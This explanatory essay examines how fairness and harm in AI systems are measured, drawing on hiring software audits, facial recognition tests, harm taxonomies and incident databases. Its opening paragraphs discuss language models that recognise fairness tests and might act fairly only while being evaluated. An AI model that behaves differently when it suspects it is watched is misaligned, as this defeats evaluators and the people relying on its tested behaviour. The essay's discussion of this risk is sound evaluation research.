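A language model may behave less consistently than face-matching software, which scores a photograph the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, large gaps appeared only with realistic prompts. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had found its new Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

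A model that recognises a fairness test could treat everyone equally during the test but not afterwards. This could happen without the model or its developer intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards fair answers mostly on questions that resemble tests, the model may learn to be fair mostly on such questions.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, though. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, disguising the comparison did not bring out large gaps. Readers of published results usually can't tell whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Developers could help by publishing how often the model suspected a test and whether its answers differed when it did.

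### Whether disclosure can include the context

A defender of disclosure can reply that these cases call for more disclosure. Hospitals could have published that they used a cost forecast to allocate care, and the police could have published their threshold. The reply is strongest in the police case, because the laboratory had already published error rates by group at five thresholds, and readers who knew the police's threshold would have known which rates to look at. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most work on explaining AI covers how a model works internally and neglects its setting. They cite earlier research on facts that often remain obscure, such as a system's public purpose, the contract terms on who owns the data, and the plans for checking the system after its launch. A government could publish these facts without any advance in machine learning.

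The context in which a general-purpose model is used is harder to disclose, because the developer may not know what customers do with the model. Raman and colleagues therefore divide the work between providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own organisation. They specify what each side should find out and disclose, but they don't prescribe outcomes, such as a maximum gap between groups, because the right outcome depends on the context.

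Providers should disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, and study how decisions made in training affect fairness later. Deployers should disclose three things:

- **Group labels**, meaning the social groups to which users belong, so that evaluators can see for whom the system works badly.
- **Personalization**, meaning what the system stores about each user and how this changes its answers.
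- **Use cases**, including any changes that the deployer made to the original model.

A chatbot that remembers past conversations may answer a long-standing user differently from a tester with a new account. Raman and colleagues want the general method for personalizing answers to be public and the specifics available to each user, partly to help people distinguish personalization from stereotyping. For example, a user who is shown cheaper flats can't tell from the answer alone whether the chatbot is helpfully using the budget she mentioned or stereotyping her because of her name.

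They also want evaluation to continue after release, with real as well as artificial data, and by outsiders as well as the company. This would address several of the failures above, because records of real decisions come from the people the system affects, at the settings in use, and often from situations that nobody designed as a test. Deployers sometimes act on such checks. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, a different technology that scans faces in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

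However, the proposal has gaps in both cases. Its group labels describe users, but the health tool's users were hospitals and the face search's users are police officers. The people at risk were patients and people with custody photographs, so the labels would have to cover everyone a system makes decisions about. Even then, an evaluator of the health tool would have known which patients were Black and what the score was for, but would still have lacked a measure of illness. A general list of disclosures is unlikely to include the right measure for every use, because choosing the measure requires understanding the use.

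Reports from the people affected would not reliably fill this gap. Raman and colleagues point out that people may not realise a system has harmed them. A patient who misses out on a care programme has no way of knowing that a different score would have got her in, and a man whose photograph appears in a list of candidates may never find out.

An annual statement of settings can also miss short-lived changes. The police raised and lowered their threshold within about a month in 2024, and such a statement could easily have missed both changes. Collecting group labels for disclosure can expose people such as noncitizens to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues would reserve demographic data for auditors and agencies. They also acknowledge that US federal agencies have struggled to compile the inventories of AI uses that a 2020 executive order requires, and that extending the duty to private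 companies would raise practical and legal problems.

Finally, nobody yet understands well how a model's training affects its fairness in later uses. Even an evaluator who has the developer's test results and a full description of the deployment cannot reliably predict how fair the model will be there. She can use the description to identify which people, settings and outcomes to examine, but she then has to measure what happens in the deployment itself.

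## How the choice of groups and units decides which bias appears

Anyone who measures how a system treats people has to choose which groups to compare and whether to count by job, by employer or by person. These choices make up a *classification scheme*, and the fourth assumption is that the scheme captures the biases that occur. For example, a table of loan approvals by sex can't show bias against a religion, and a bank's national figures can hide what happens in one branch. Some of the best evidence comes from hiring software, because US regulators have a numerical rule for comparing groups and because one vendor let outsiders study four years of its decisions.

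### The four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants that a system recommends or accepts. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software recommends 50 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, the first group's impact ratio is 50/70, or 0.71.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, a difference that may justify an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination. Agencies may also act on smaller differences that are both statistically and practically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) now considers unconstitutional.

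The ratio alone is a crude test when few people apply. If ten people from each group apply and the software picks five from one and seven from the other, the ratio is 0.71, but one more pick from the first group would raise it to 0.86. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the rule can often flag employers who treat groups equally and clear some who do not. In later simulations, *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found frequent false alarms even when the groups did not differ. Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of them.

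The usual test compares the gap between two groups with the gaps that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the group with the highest selection rate, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group of interest, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. With ten applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 70 per cent give a z of 0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. With 100 in each group, the same rates give a z of 2.9.

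Suppose an employer uses the software for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 (group A) |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (group B) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule and the significance test, but a report on the whole employer shows perfect equality. If the first job pays twice as much as the second, group A has good reason to complain, but the pooled figures don't support the complaint.

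Pooling jobs can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job accepts 80 per cent of applicants from each group and another accepts 30 per cent. If most of group A apply for the second job and most of group B for the first, group A's pooled rate will be lower. The classic case is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had mostly applied to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants of both sexes. Checking whether the software treats two applicants for the same job differently requires looking at each job separately. Pooled rates measure how the groups fare overall, including the effect of where they apply.

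### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to real decisions at both levels. It used records from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The average position received about 2,400 applications, so recruiters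 were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend. The model doesn't receive the applicant's name, race or gender.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the selection rate was 58.3 per cent for White applicants, 56.8 for Hispanic, 53.3 for Asian and 52.5 for Black applicants. The Black rate is 0.90 of the White rate, which passes the rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same kind of result. The gap of nearly six percentage points between the White and Black rates is still a bias in the descriptive sense, and is far too large to be chance with so many applications.

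The results changed when the team analysed each position separately, as the US guidelines tell employers to do when measuring adverse impact. Enough applicants had stated their race to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 of them (10.62 per cent) showed it. Those 82 positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32 per cent of the analysed positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74 per cent of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

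The share of applications and the share of applicants are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 26 per cent of Black *applicants* applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26 per cent is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70 per cent. If a woman applies for four jobs and one shows adverse impact, she counts as an affected applicant, but only one of her four applications counts as affected.

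The summary explains the effect of pooling with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the real data, pooling seems to have shrunk the gaps more than cancelled them. Black applicants had a lower average impact ratio than White applicants in every occupational group in the paper, but averaging the large gaps in some positions with smaller gaps in others hid the large ones. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten positions or fewer.

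The study does not establish why the gaps arose. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Bana guesses that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have known poverty may treat risk differently from those who have not. The models also learn to favour people who resemble an employer's current staff, who may not be diverse.

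Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. They did not know whom the employers would have rejected without the software, so Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. Kline and colleagues sent employers fictitious résumés and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions, but their measure is too different for a direct comparison.

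### The audit that pymetrics passed

Some years before these findings, pymetrics had passed an outside audit. A team from Northeastern University conducted it in the summer of 2020 and published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call it a *cooperative audit* because the company gave the auditors its source code, internal manuals and some of its data. Pymetrics paid the university before receiving the findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable ones. Four of the paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, but according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

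The auditors examined five things:

1. **The calculation.** The code computed impact ratios correctly for five racial or ethnic groups and two genders.
2. **The inputs.** The models did not use demographic data.
3. **Manipulation by clients.** The auditors ran distorted training data through the code, of the kind a dishonest employer might supply, but they could not get a biased model past the tests.
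4. **Manipulation or carelessness by staff.** A data scientist could technically release an untested model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely.
5. **Missing game results.** The company's way of filling these in affected some groups more than others, but not enough to change the outcome of the tests.

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report for the company's clients, the auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. They removed the description of how pymetrics trains its models from the public version at the company's request, and published a less detailed description in the paper.

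Pymetrics could pass the audit and still have the problem that Bommasani and colleagues found, because the auditors did not check the models' results for real applicants. They checked the test that pymetrics runs before releasing a model, which uses a sample of people who have already played the games, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. The auditors pointed out that this sample might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. A model can treat groups equally in the sample but unequally among the people who apply to one bank for one role.

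pymetrics told the auditors that it also tested models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. If it did this throughout the period, it did not prevent adverse impact in the 82 positions. The audit was competent and unusually open about its scope, but a customer who read only that pymetrics had passed could easily have missed the scope. Even Bana, who studies the subject, had expected the company's models to be an example of best practice.

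### People rejected everywhere

An auditor can also count by person across many employers. This matters when employers share a vendor, because one applicant may face that vendor's software repeatedly. In 2023, more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used software from HireVue, another vendor.

Bommasani and colleagues use *systemic rejection* to mean that a person is rejected from every position she applies to. If four positions each rejected 42 per cent of applicants, about the average in the pymetrics data, and their decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all of them (0.42 to the fourth power). In the data, 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all of them, as were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. More than 35,000 people applied to exactly four positions, but the figure for ten rests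 on only about 20 people.

This is partly because applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so every model scores them on the same results. In 42 cases, employers used the same model as another company, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other.

To find out whether independent employers produce the same pattern, the researchers reanalysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large US companies. The rate of systemic rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. I put limited weight on this comparison because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would do badly everywhere even if every employer made its own careful judgement.

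In a more informative simulation, the team ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every position by the models' own standard. But a person applying to plausible positions would need about 25 applications to have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

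No employer could have discovered this from its own records, even if it sorted them by race and sex, because they show only its own rejections. The people rejected everywhere also need not share a race, sex or other legally protected attribute, so a report with perfect figures for every protected group could leave them out.

### Combined groups

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration that the choice of groups matters. They tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could guess gender from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's software made mistakes on 6.3 per cent of the faces. Its error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 12.9 per cent for people with darker skin, but 20.8 per cent for women with darker skin and zero for men with lighter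 skin. Separate tables by gender and skin colour would have shown a problem, but not how heavily it fell on women with darker skin.

These results are out of date because the companies changed their products. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named had improved on the combination of skin colour and gender measured in the first study. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's had fallen from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Amazon's software, which the first study had not covered, had the same kind of gap and was wrong about 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women.

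The audit of pymetrics left out combined groups, although the company had been interested in examining them. Wilson and colleagues explain that the US regulator did not treat these groups as protected categories, and that a company might face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to benefit a group outside the regulations. Bommasani and colleagues later examined combined groups using the real applications.

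| Group | Selection rate | Average impact ratio | Share of analysed positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 0.96 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.80 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.81 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
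| White men | 58.3% | 0.92 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A report by gender would show almost no adverse impact, but one by race and gender together would show that 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. That sounds much worse than the 25.9 per cent for Black applicants as a whole.

Much of that increase probably comes from how the impact ratio is calculated. The models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men, and both at nearly the same rate as Black applicants overall. But the ratio compares each group with the most selected one, and splitting applicants into more groups makes it more likely that one small group has a very high rate. White men were selected at the same rate as White applicants overall, yet their average ratio was 0.92 instead of 0.96. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the combined groups show much the same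 disparities as the racial groups. Combining categories revealed a severe bias in *Gender Shades* but added little here, and nobody could have known this without testing the combined groups.

### Groups that the tests leave out

An auditor can combine categories only if someone has recorded them. pymetrics offered applicants the US government's racial categories, although its customers were hiring worldwide. About 220,000 applicants gave India as their country, more than any other country except the United States. Most of those who answered presumably chose "Asian". An auditor cannot tell from these records whether the models favoured some *castes*, the hereditary groups that still affect work and marriage in much of South Asia.

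Tests of language models often omit caste. BBQ, a widely used set of questions that American researchers published in 2022, covers nine attributes, including race, religion, disability and physical appearance, but not caste. Hiring experiments that swap a typically Black American name for a typically White one would also miss caste bias, because those names do not signal caste the way Indian surnames do.

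Researchers have found caste bias in language models when they have tested for it. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 105 sentences with a blank to fill, such as one about a sewage cleaner, and the model chose the stereotyped caste about three-quarters of the time. *DECASTE*, a paper from the same year, found that several language models linked oppressed castes with lower education and status. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and completing a sentence with a stereotype is different from rejecting a job applicant. Still, the results show that a model could pass a standard American bias test while having a bias that matters to hundreds of millions of people.

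In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications ranging from the international list of diseases to racial categories under apartheid. They argued that every set of categories makes some things visible and hides others, and that people stop noticing the choice once the categories are part of everyday forms and records. For example, "Asian" on an American form puts a Brahmin from Delhi, a Dalit from Bihar and a third-generation Korean American in the same row of the table, though an official in Washington may find the category natural.

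### When nobody records the group

Answers are often missing even for the categories a form includes. About 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not state their race, and 52 per cent did not state their gender. The company had told its auditors that more than 75 per cent of players completed its optional survey. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so many of the applicants with missing answers probably never saw the question.

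Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. Some of the applicants who left out their race must be Black or Asian people who applied to the positions with adverse impact, and some positions had too few answers to analyse. They seem right about the number of people affected, but the gaps themselves could be larger or smaller than measured if people who withheld their race also played the games differently. In an internal study of four clients, pymetrics found that willingness to answer was similar across groups. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether the people who answered scored like those who did not.

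Official data on race at work is also about to become scarcer in the United States. Since 1966, large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, by type of job. In July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, proposed abolishing these reports and similar ones from unions, schools and state governments (EEOC, 2026). According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the commission voted 2 to 1 on 8 December to end the requirement for companies. The commission had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, although they could not have revealed the gaps at pymetrics because they count the people a company employs and not those it turns away.

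There are good reasons not to record people's race, caste, disability or sexuality. The data can leak, and an employer or a government can misuse it. Some Dalits change their surnames so that colleagues will not learn their caste, and answering a survey meant to protect them would mean revealing it. Companies also have a selfish reason not to collect group data, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a vendor that holds none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own paper will discourage other vendors from collecting or sharing such data.

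The pymetrics study shows one way to limit the risk. Applicants volunteered the information, the company kept it out of the models' inputs, and the researchers received it without names. Their contract required them to encrypt the stored data, log everyone with access, and delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement ending. Disclosure to a chosen party was enough to find the bias, so nobody's race had to be made public. However, the arrangement depended on a company willing to take part, and it could not supply answers to questions that employers had not allowed anyone to ask.

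### How finely to divide the results

An auditor might divide the results by every job and every combination of attributes to find bias that pooled figures can hide, but some of the gaps she finds will arise by chance. If she tests 1,000 jobs at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she will get about 50 significant results even if the software treats every group equally.

Statisticians have an answer to this, and Bommasani and colleagues used it. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* starts by ranking the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. With 772 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/772, the second smallest with twice that number, the third with three times that number, and so on. It finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its own limit, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted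 results should then be flukes, or about four of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. (This is approximate. The researchers compared each group with whichever one had the highest rate in that position, which makes chance gaps look bigger.)

| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
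| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The correction removed most of the apparent cases against Hispanic and White applicants, but more than half of those against Black and Asian applicants remained. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding. Some of the removed cases may have been real, since a stricter test misses more true differences, especially in positions with few applicants. The researchers add that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcing the law. An agency investigating one employer over one job doesn't need to correct for hundreds of tests at other companies.

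No correction can make up for having too few people in each group. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 80 combinations. An average pymetrics position had about 970 applications from people who stated their race, or about 12 per combination on average. Selection rates of 50 and 70 per cent would not differ significantly in groups that small, so a bias of that size could go unnoticed in a table that seemed to cover everyone.

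An auditor can get more from limited data by choosing a few groups before she looks at the results, based on who has faced discrimination in that place and kind of work. In India, this would mean including caste. She can also search more widely, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with language models, and treat what she finds as a suspicion to check on new data. If the system stays in use for years, the next year's applicants can provide that data.

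## How lists of harms decide which harms are recorded

Even a report that covers the right groups will miss the harms that nobody measures. A lender could publish approval rates for every combination of race, sex and age without revealing that its chatbot talks down to older customers, or that a borrower's violent ex-husband used its app to find out where she lives. Harm is a setback to people's interests and takes many forms, so recording it systematically requires a list. Bowker and Star's argument that categories make some things visible and hide others applies to these lists too.

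### Five kinds of harm and one scandal

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms and sorts the harms into five types.

- *Representational harms* are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a social group, or its absence where it ought to appear. For example, searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements mentioning arrests.
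- *Allocative harms* are unfair losses of money or opportunity, such as a wrongly refused mortgage.
- *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a product works less well for some groups. Speech recognition software had a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers, and some people changed how they talked so that such software would understand them.
- *Interpersonal harms* damage people's relations with each other or their control over their own lives. They include breaches of privacy, and stalking by a former partner who still has access to the app for a woman's car.
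- *Social-system harms* are large-scale effects, such as the spread of false information, the erosion of civil liberties and the pollution caused by computing.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved all five types of harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families suffered severe financial hardship, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. A report on the scandal would differ greatly depending on which type of harm its author had in mind.

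| Type of harm | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The state treated families with foreign backgrounds as likely cheats | The money they lost |
| Allocative | Families lost benefits and fell into debt | The insult, and the children in foster care |
| Quality of service | The algorithm worked worse for some groups than for others | What officials did to a family after an error |
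| Interpersonal | Parents lost control of their lives, and some lost their children | The pattern across thousands of cases |
| Social-system | A government fell, and citizens had reason to distrust the state | Which families suffered, and how badly |

Shelby and colleagues do not want people to choose just one type of harm, because several often occur together. About 80 per cent of their sources contained more than one type. But even someone who chose all five types would not have recorded that the state separated children from their parents. This belongs under interpersonal harm, but none of the sub-types there mentions it, and a team testing a fraud model in advance might easily have overlooked it.

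The list also depends on where the researchers looked. They searched mainly computing research, using terms that included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and unsurprisingly both became headings. They acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic and Eurocentric, and that they did not cover the work of community campaigners.

### What researchers have learned to measure

A developer that wants to report on a type of harm also needs a way to measure it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected the measures that computer scientists have proposed. They searched two large databases for papers on 11 ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy, then followed citations and asked experts for more papers. They found 257 papers containing 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded which part of an AI system it examines and which of the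 five types of harm it could warn of.

Of the 791 measures, 57.3 per cent assess the model and 42.6 per cent assess its output. Only 25.4 per cent assess how users interact with the output, and 16.2 per cent assess the data. Some measures assess more than one of these. In the Dutch case, there would be many ways to test how the algorithm scored families but few to test how officials treated the families it flagged.

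| Main type of harm | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% |
| Social-system | 205 | 25.9% |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% |
| Quality of service | 53 | 6.7% |

The low figures for representational and quality-of-service harm are less worrying than they look, because one good measure can be enough and the same calculation often measures several types of harm. For example, Rismani and colleagues classified a gap in error rates as allocative, representational or quality-of-service harm depending on how the original paper described it.

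The high figures are more misleading. Of the 205 measures of social-system harm, 139 come from work on transparency, and many of these test how good an explanation is or whether users understand it. Others measure energy use and emissions. None of the 205 covers cultural, socio-economic or political harm, so none would have registered the fall of the Dutch government. Nearly half the measures of interpersonal harm concern privacy, and none concerns stalking or other violence that technology makes easier.

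Suppose a company publishes every one of these scores that applies to its product. Its report would be very long and would seem to cover all five types of harm. Fairness alone accounts for 367 of the measures, many of which compare the same groups in slightly different ways. But the report would not show whether men were using the product to track their former partners, or whether it was putting people out of work, because researchers have not proposed a score for either. The company would have hidden nothing, but the lack of bad scores would not be evidence that these harms were absent.

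Good scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Most measures describe a system at a single moment, but harms such as debt and distrust build up over years. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring.

The review counts what researchers proposed, which may differ from what companies use. Its main search ended in 2023, so it misses most of the tests written since then for chatbots and AI agents. Some of the categories it found empty may now have tests.

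### Looking for bias in everyday errands

Another way to find harms is to search widely, without deciding in advance what to look for. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for a user, in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. The EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software concentrate on listed uses, such as employment and education. An agent that books appointments and answers letters makes many small decisions outside those areas.

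To avoid choosing the situations themselves, Alexander and colleagues started from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days, which divides daily life into 17 domains and 465 activities. They removed vague or unsuitable activities and paired 268 of the rest with each of race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a short scene that ended in a choice between two reasonable actions and did not hint at the group being tested. The model then generated 20 fictional people from each group, played the part of each one, and selected the action that person would take.

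The team kept 506 cases, from all 17 domains, in which the groups' choices differed significantly. The last column below shows how urgently members of the public thought each case needed review, out of the 306 cases they saw.

| Situation and choice | Invented people who made that choice, out of 20 per group | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview: join the other applicants' conversation | Pacific Islander 13, Black 5, White 0, Asian 0 | 1 |
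| A spreading rash: book a clinic through an app instead of phoning one nearby | Asian 18, White 13, Native American 0, Pacific Islander 0 | 12 |
| A stranger trying the front door: set off the siren | Women 16, non-binary people 11, men 3 | 29 |
| A census reminder: answer online now | Very conservative 5, every other political group 20 | 41 |
| A class: make your own name tag | Non-binary people 20, women 18, men 10 | 276 |
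| A child's bedtime: read the extra page | Very conservative 17, liberal 8 | 306 |

None of these choices is disastrous, but their effects could add up. Alexander and colleagues describe an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It phones the clinic instead of booking online and texts the plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, which leaves the user with fewer records if she later wants a refund or needs to complain. The agents also made groups look more uniform than real groups are. In 48.6 per cent of the cases, everyone in at least one group chose the same action.

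The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the team was looking for it. When a scene produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 wrote a new one, up to three attempts per combination. If no groups had really differed and every combination had used all three attempts, about 115 cases would have passed a 5 per cent significance test by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 506.

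Two other models, from Google and Alibaba, ranked the groups in broadly the same order in more than 90 per cent of the 306 cases. This agreement provides only limited support, because they played the same invented people. GPT-5.4 had written each description to address the question behind the scene, so it could already have included the detail that a Native American character would rather phone. The other models would then have been following a stereotype in the description. Real agents may also have less information about a user's identity, or have to infer it.

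### Which biases the public thought mattered

Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices. They barely agreed with each other. When two people saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. The pooled choices still showed a pattern, with 70 cases ranking clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

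A list of high-risk domains would not have predicted these priorities well. The high-ranking cases came from 16 of the 17 domains, and the domain explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation. Participants cared more when the stakes seemed high or when everyone in a group acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology.

The participants' written reasons suggest caution about letting a public vote decide which harms to record. They often set a case aside because the behaviour seemed realistic. One participant objected that the siren case portrayed women as frightened, while another thought a woman would naturally act that way. Someone who believes a stereotype is unlikely to report it as a bias. Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall, even though non-binary characters repeatedly sought privacy, which made them seem alike. The participants were not chosen to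 represent the groups in the cases, and people from those groups might have ranked them differently.

### How an event becomes an entry in a database

Incident databases record harms that people say have happened. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, is public and relies largely on news articles that contributors send in. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current rules. An editor checks whether a report describes a specific event, whether it identifies an AI system that helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. If the report meets these criteria, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and adds tags for the developer, the user of the system and those harmed.

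Other researchers can then sort the entries by type of harm, and by 2024 one team had classified 214 of the more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, report that definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreements among the people sorting the entries. It is particularly hard to establish that an intangible harm, such as an insult to a group, has definitely occurred.

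Requiring a specific event keeps out speculation, but also much of the evidence about bias. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a source as an "issue" rather than an incident if it shows only a statistical disparity and no identifiable events. The gaps in Black applicants' selection rates at pymetrics could be filed as either, since they came from real decisions but no single rejection was demonstrably biased. The 506 simulated cases in the atlas would not qualify as incidents. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), the database's staff explain that they added the issue category after accumulating a backlog of material that did not fit their "eventy" definition of an incident.

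Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are spread over thousands of people and are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. The Dutch scandal, for example, is a single entry, although each family could have had its own, and nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended.

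The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 described one person, while others summarised many cases. They estimated that the total number of instances was between 10,014 and 110,025.

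The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is counting. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held 9,218. The OECD uses language models to sort news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an article published more than four days after the event it covers is likely to create a separate entry.

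### What never reaches the database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that a harm must meet to appear in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, and a record must survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must collect the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded half of the remaining harms, one in 64 would appear in the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, but they surely differ by type of harm. A fatal crash involving a driverless car, for example, will probably meet all six conditions.

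Their example of a harm that would probably fail is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No borrower can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. The job applicants whom every employer rejected are in a similar position, since each knows only that she didn't get the job.

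*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed records of their systems' failures, but that outsiders cannot study records that companies keep private. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it does not require the authorities to publish those reports, and its definition of "serious" excludes many harms.

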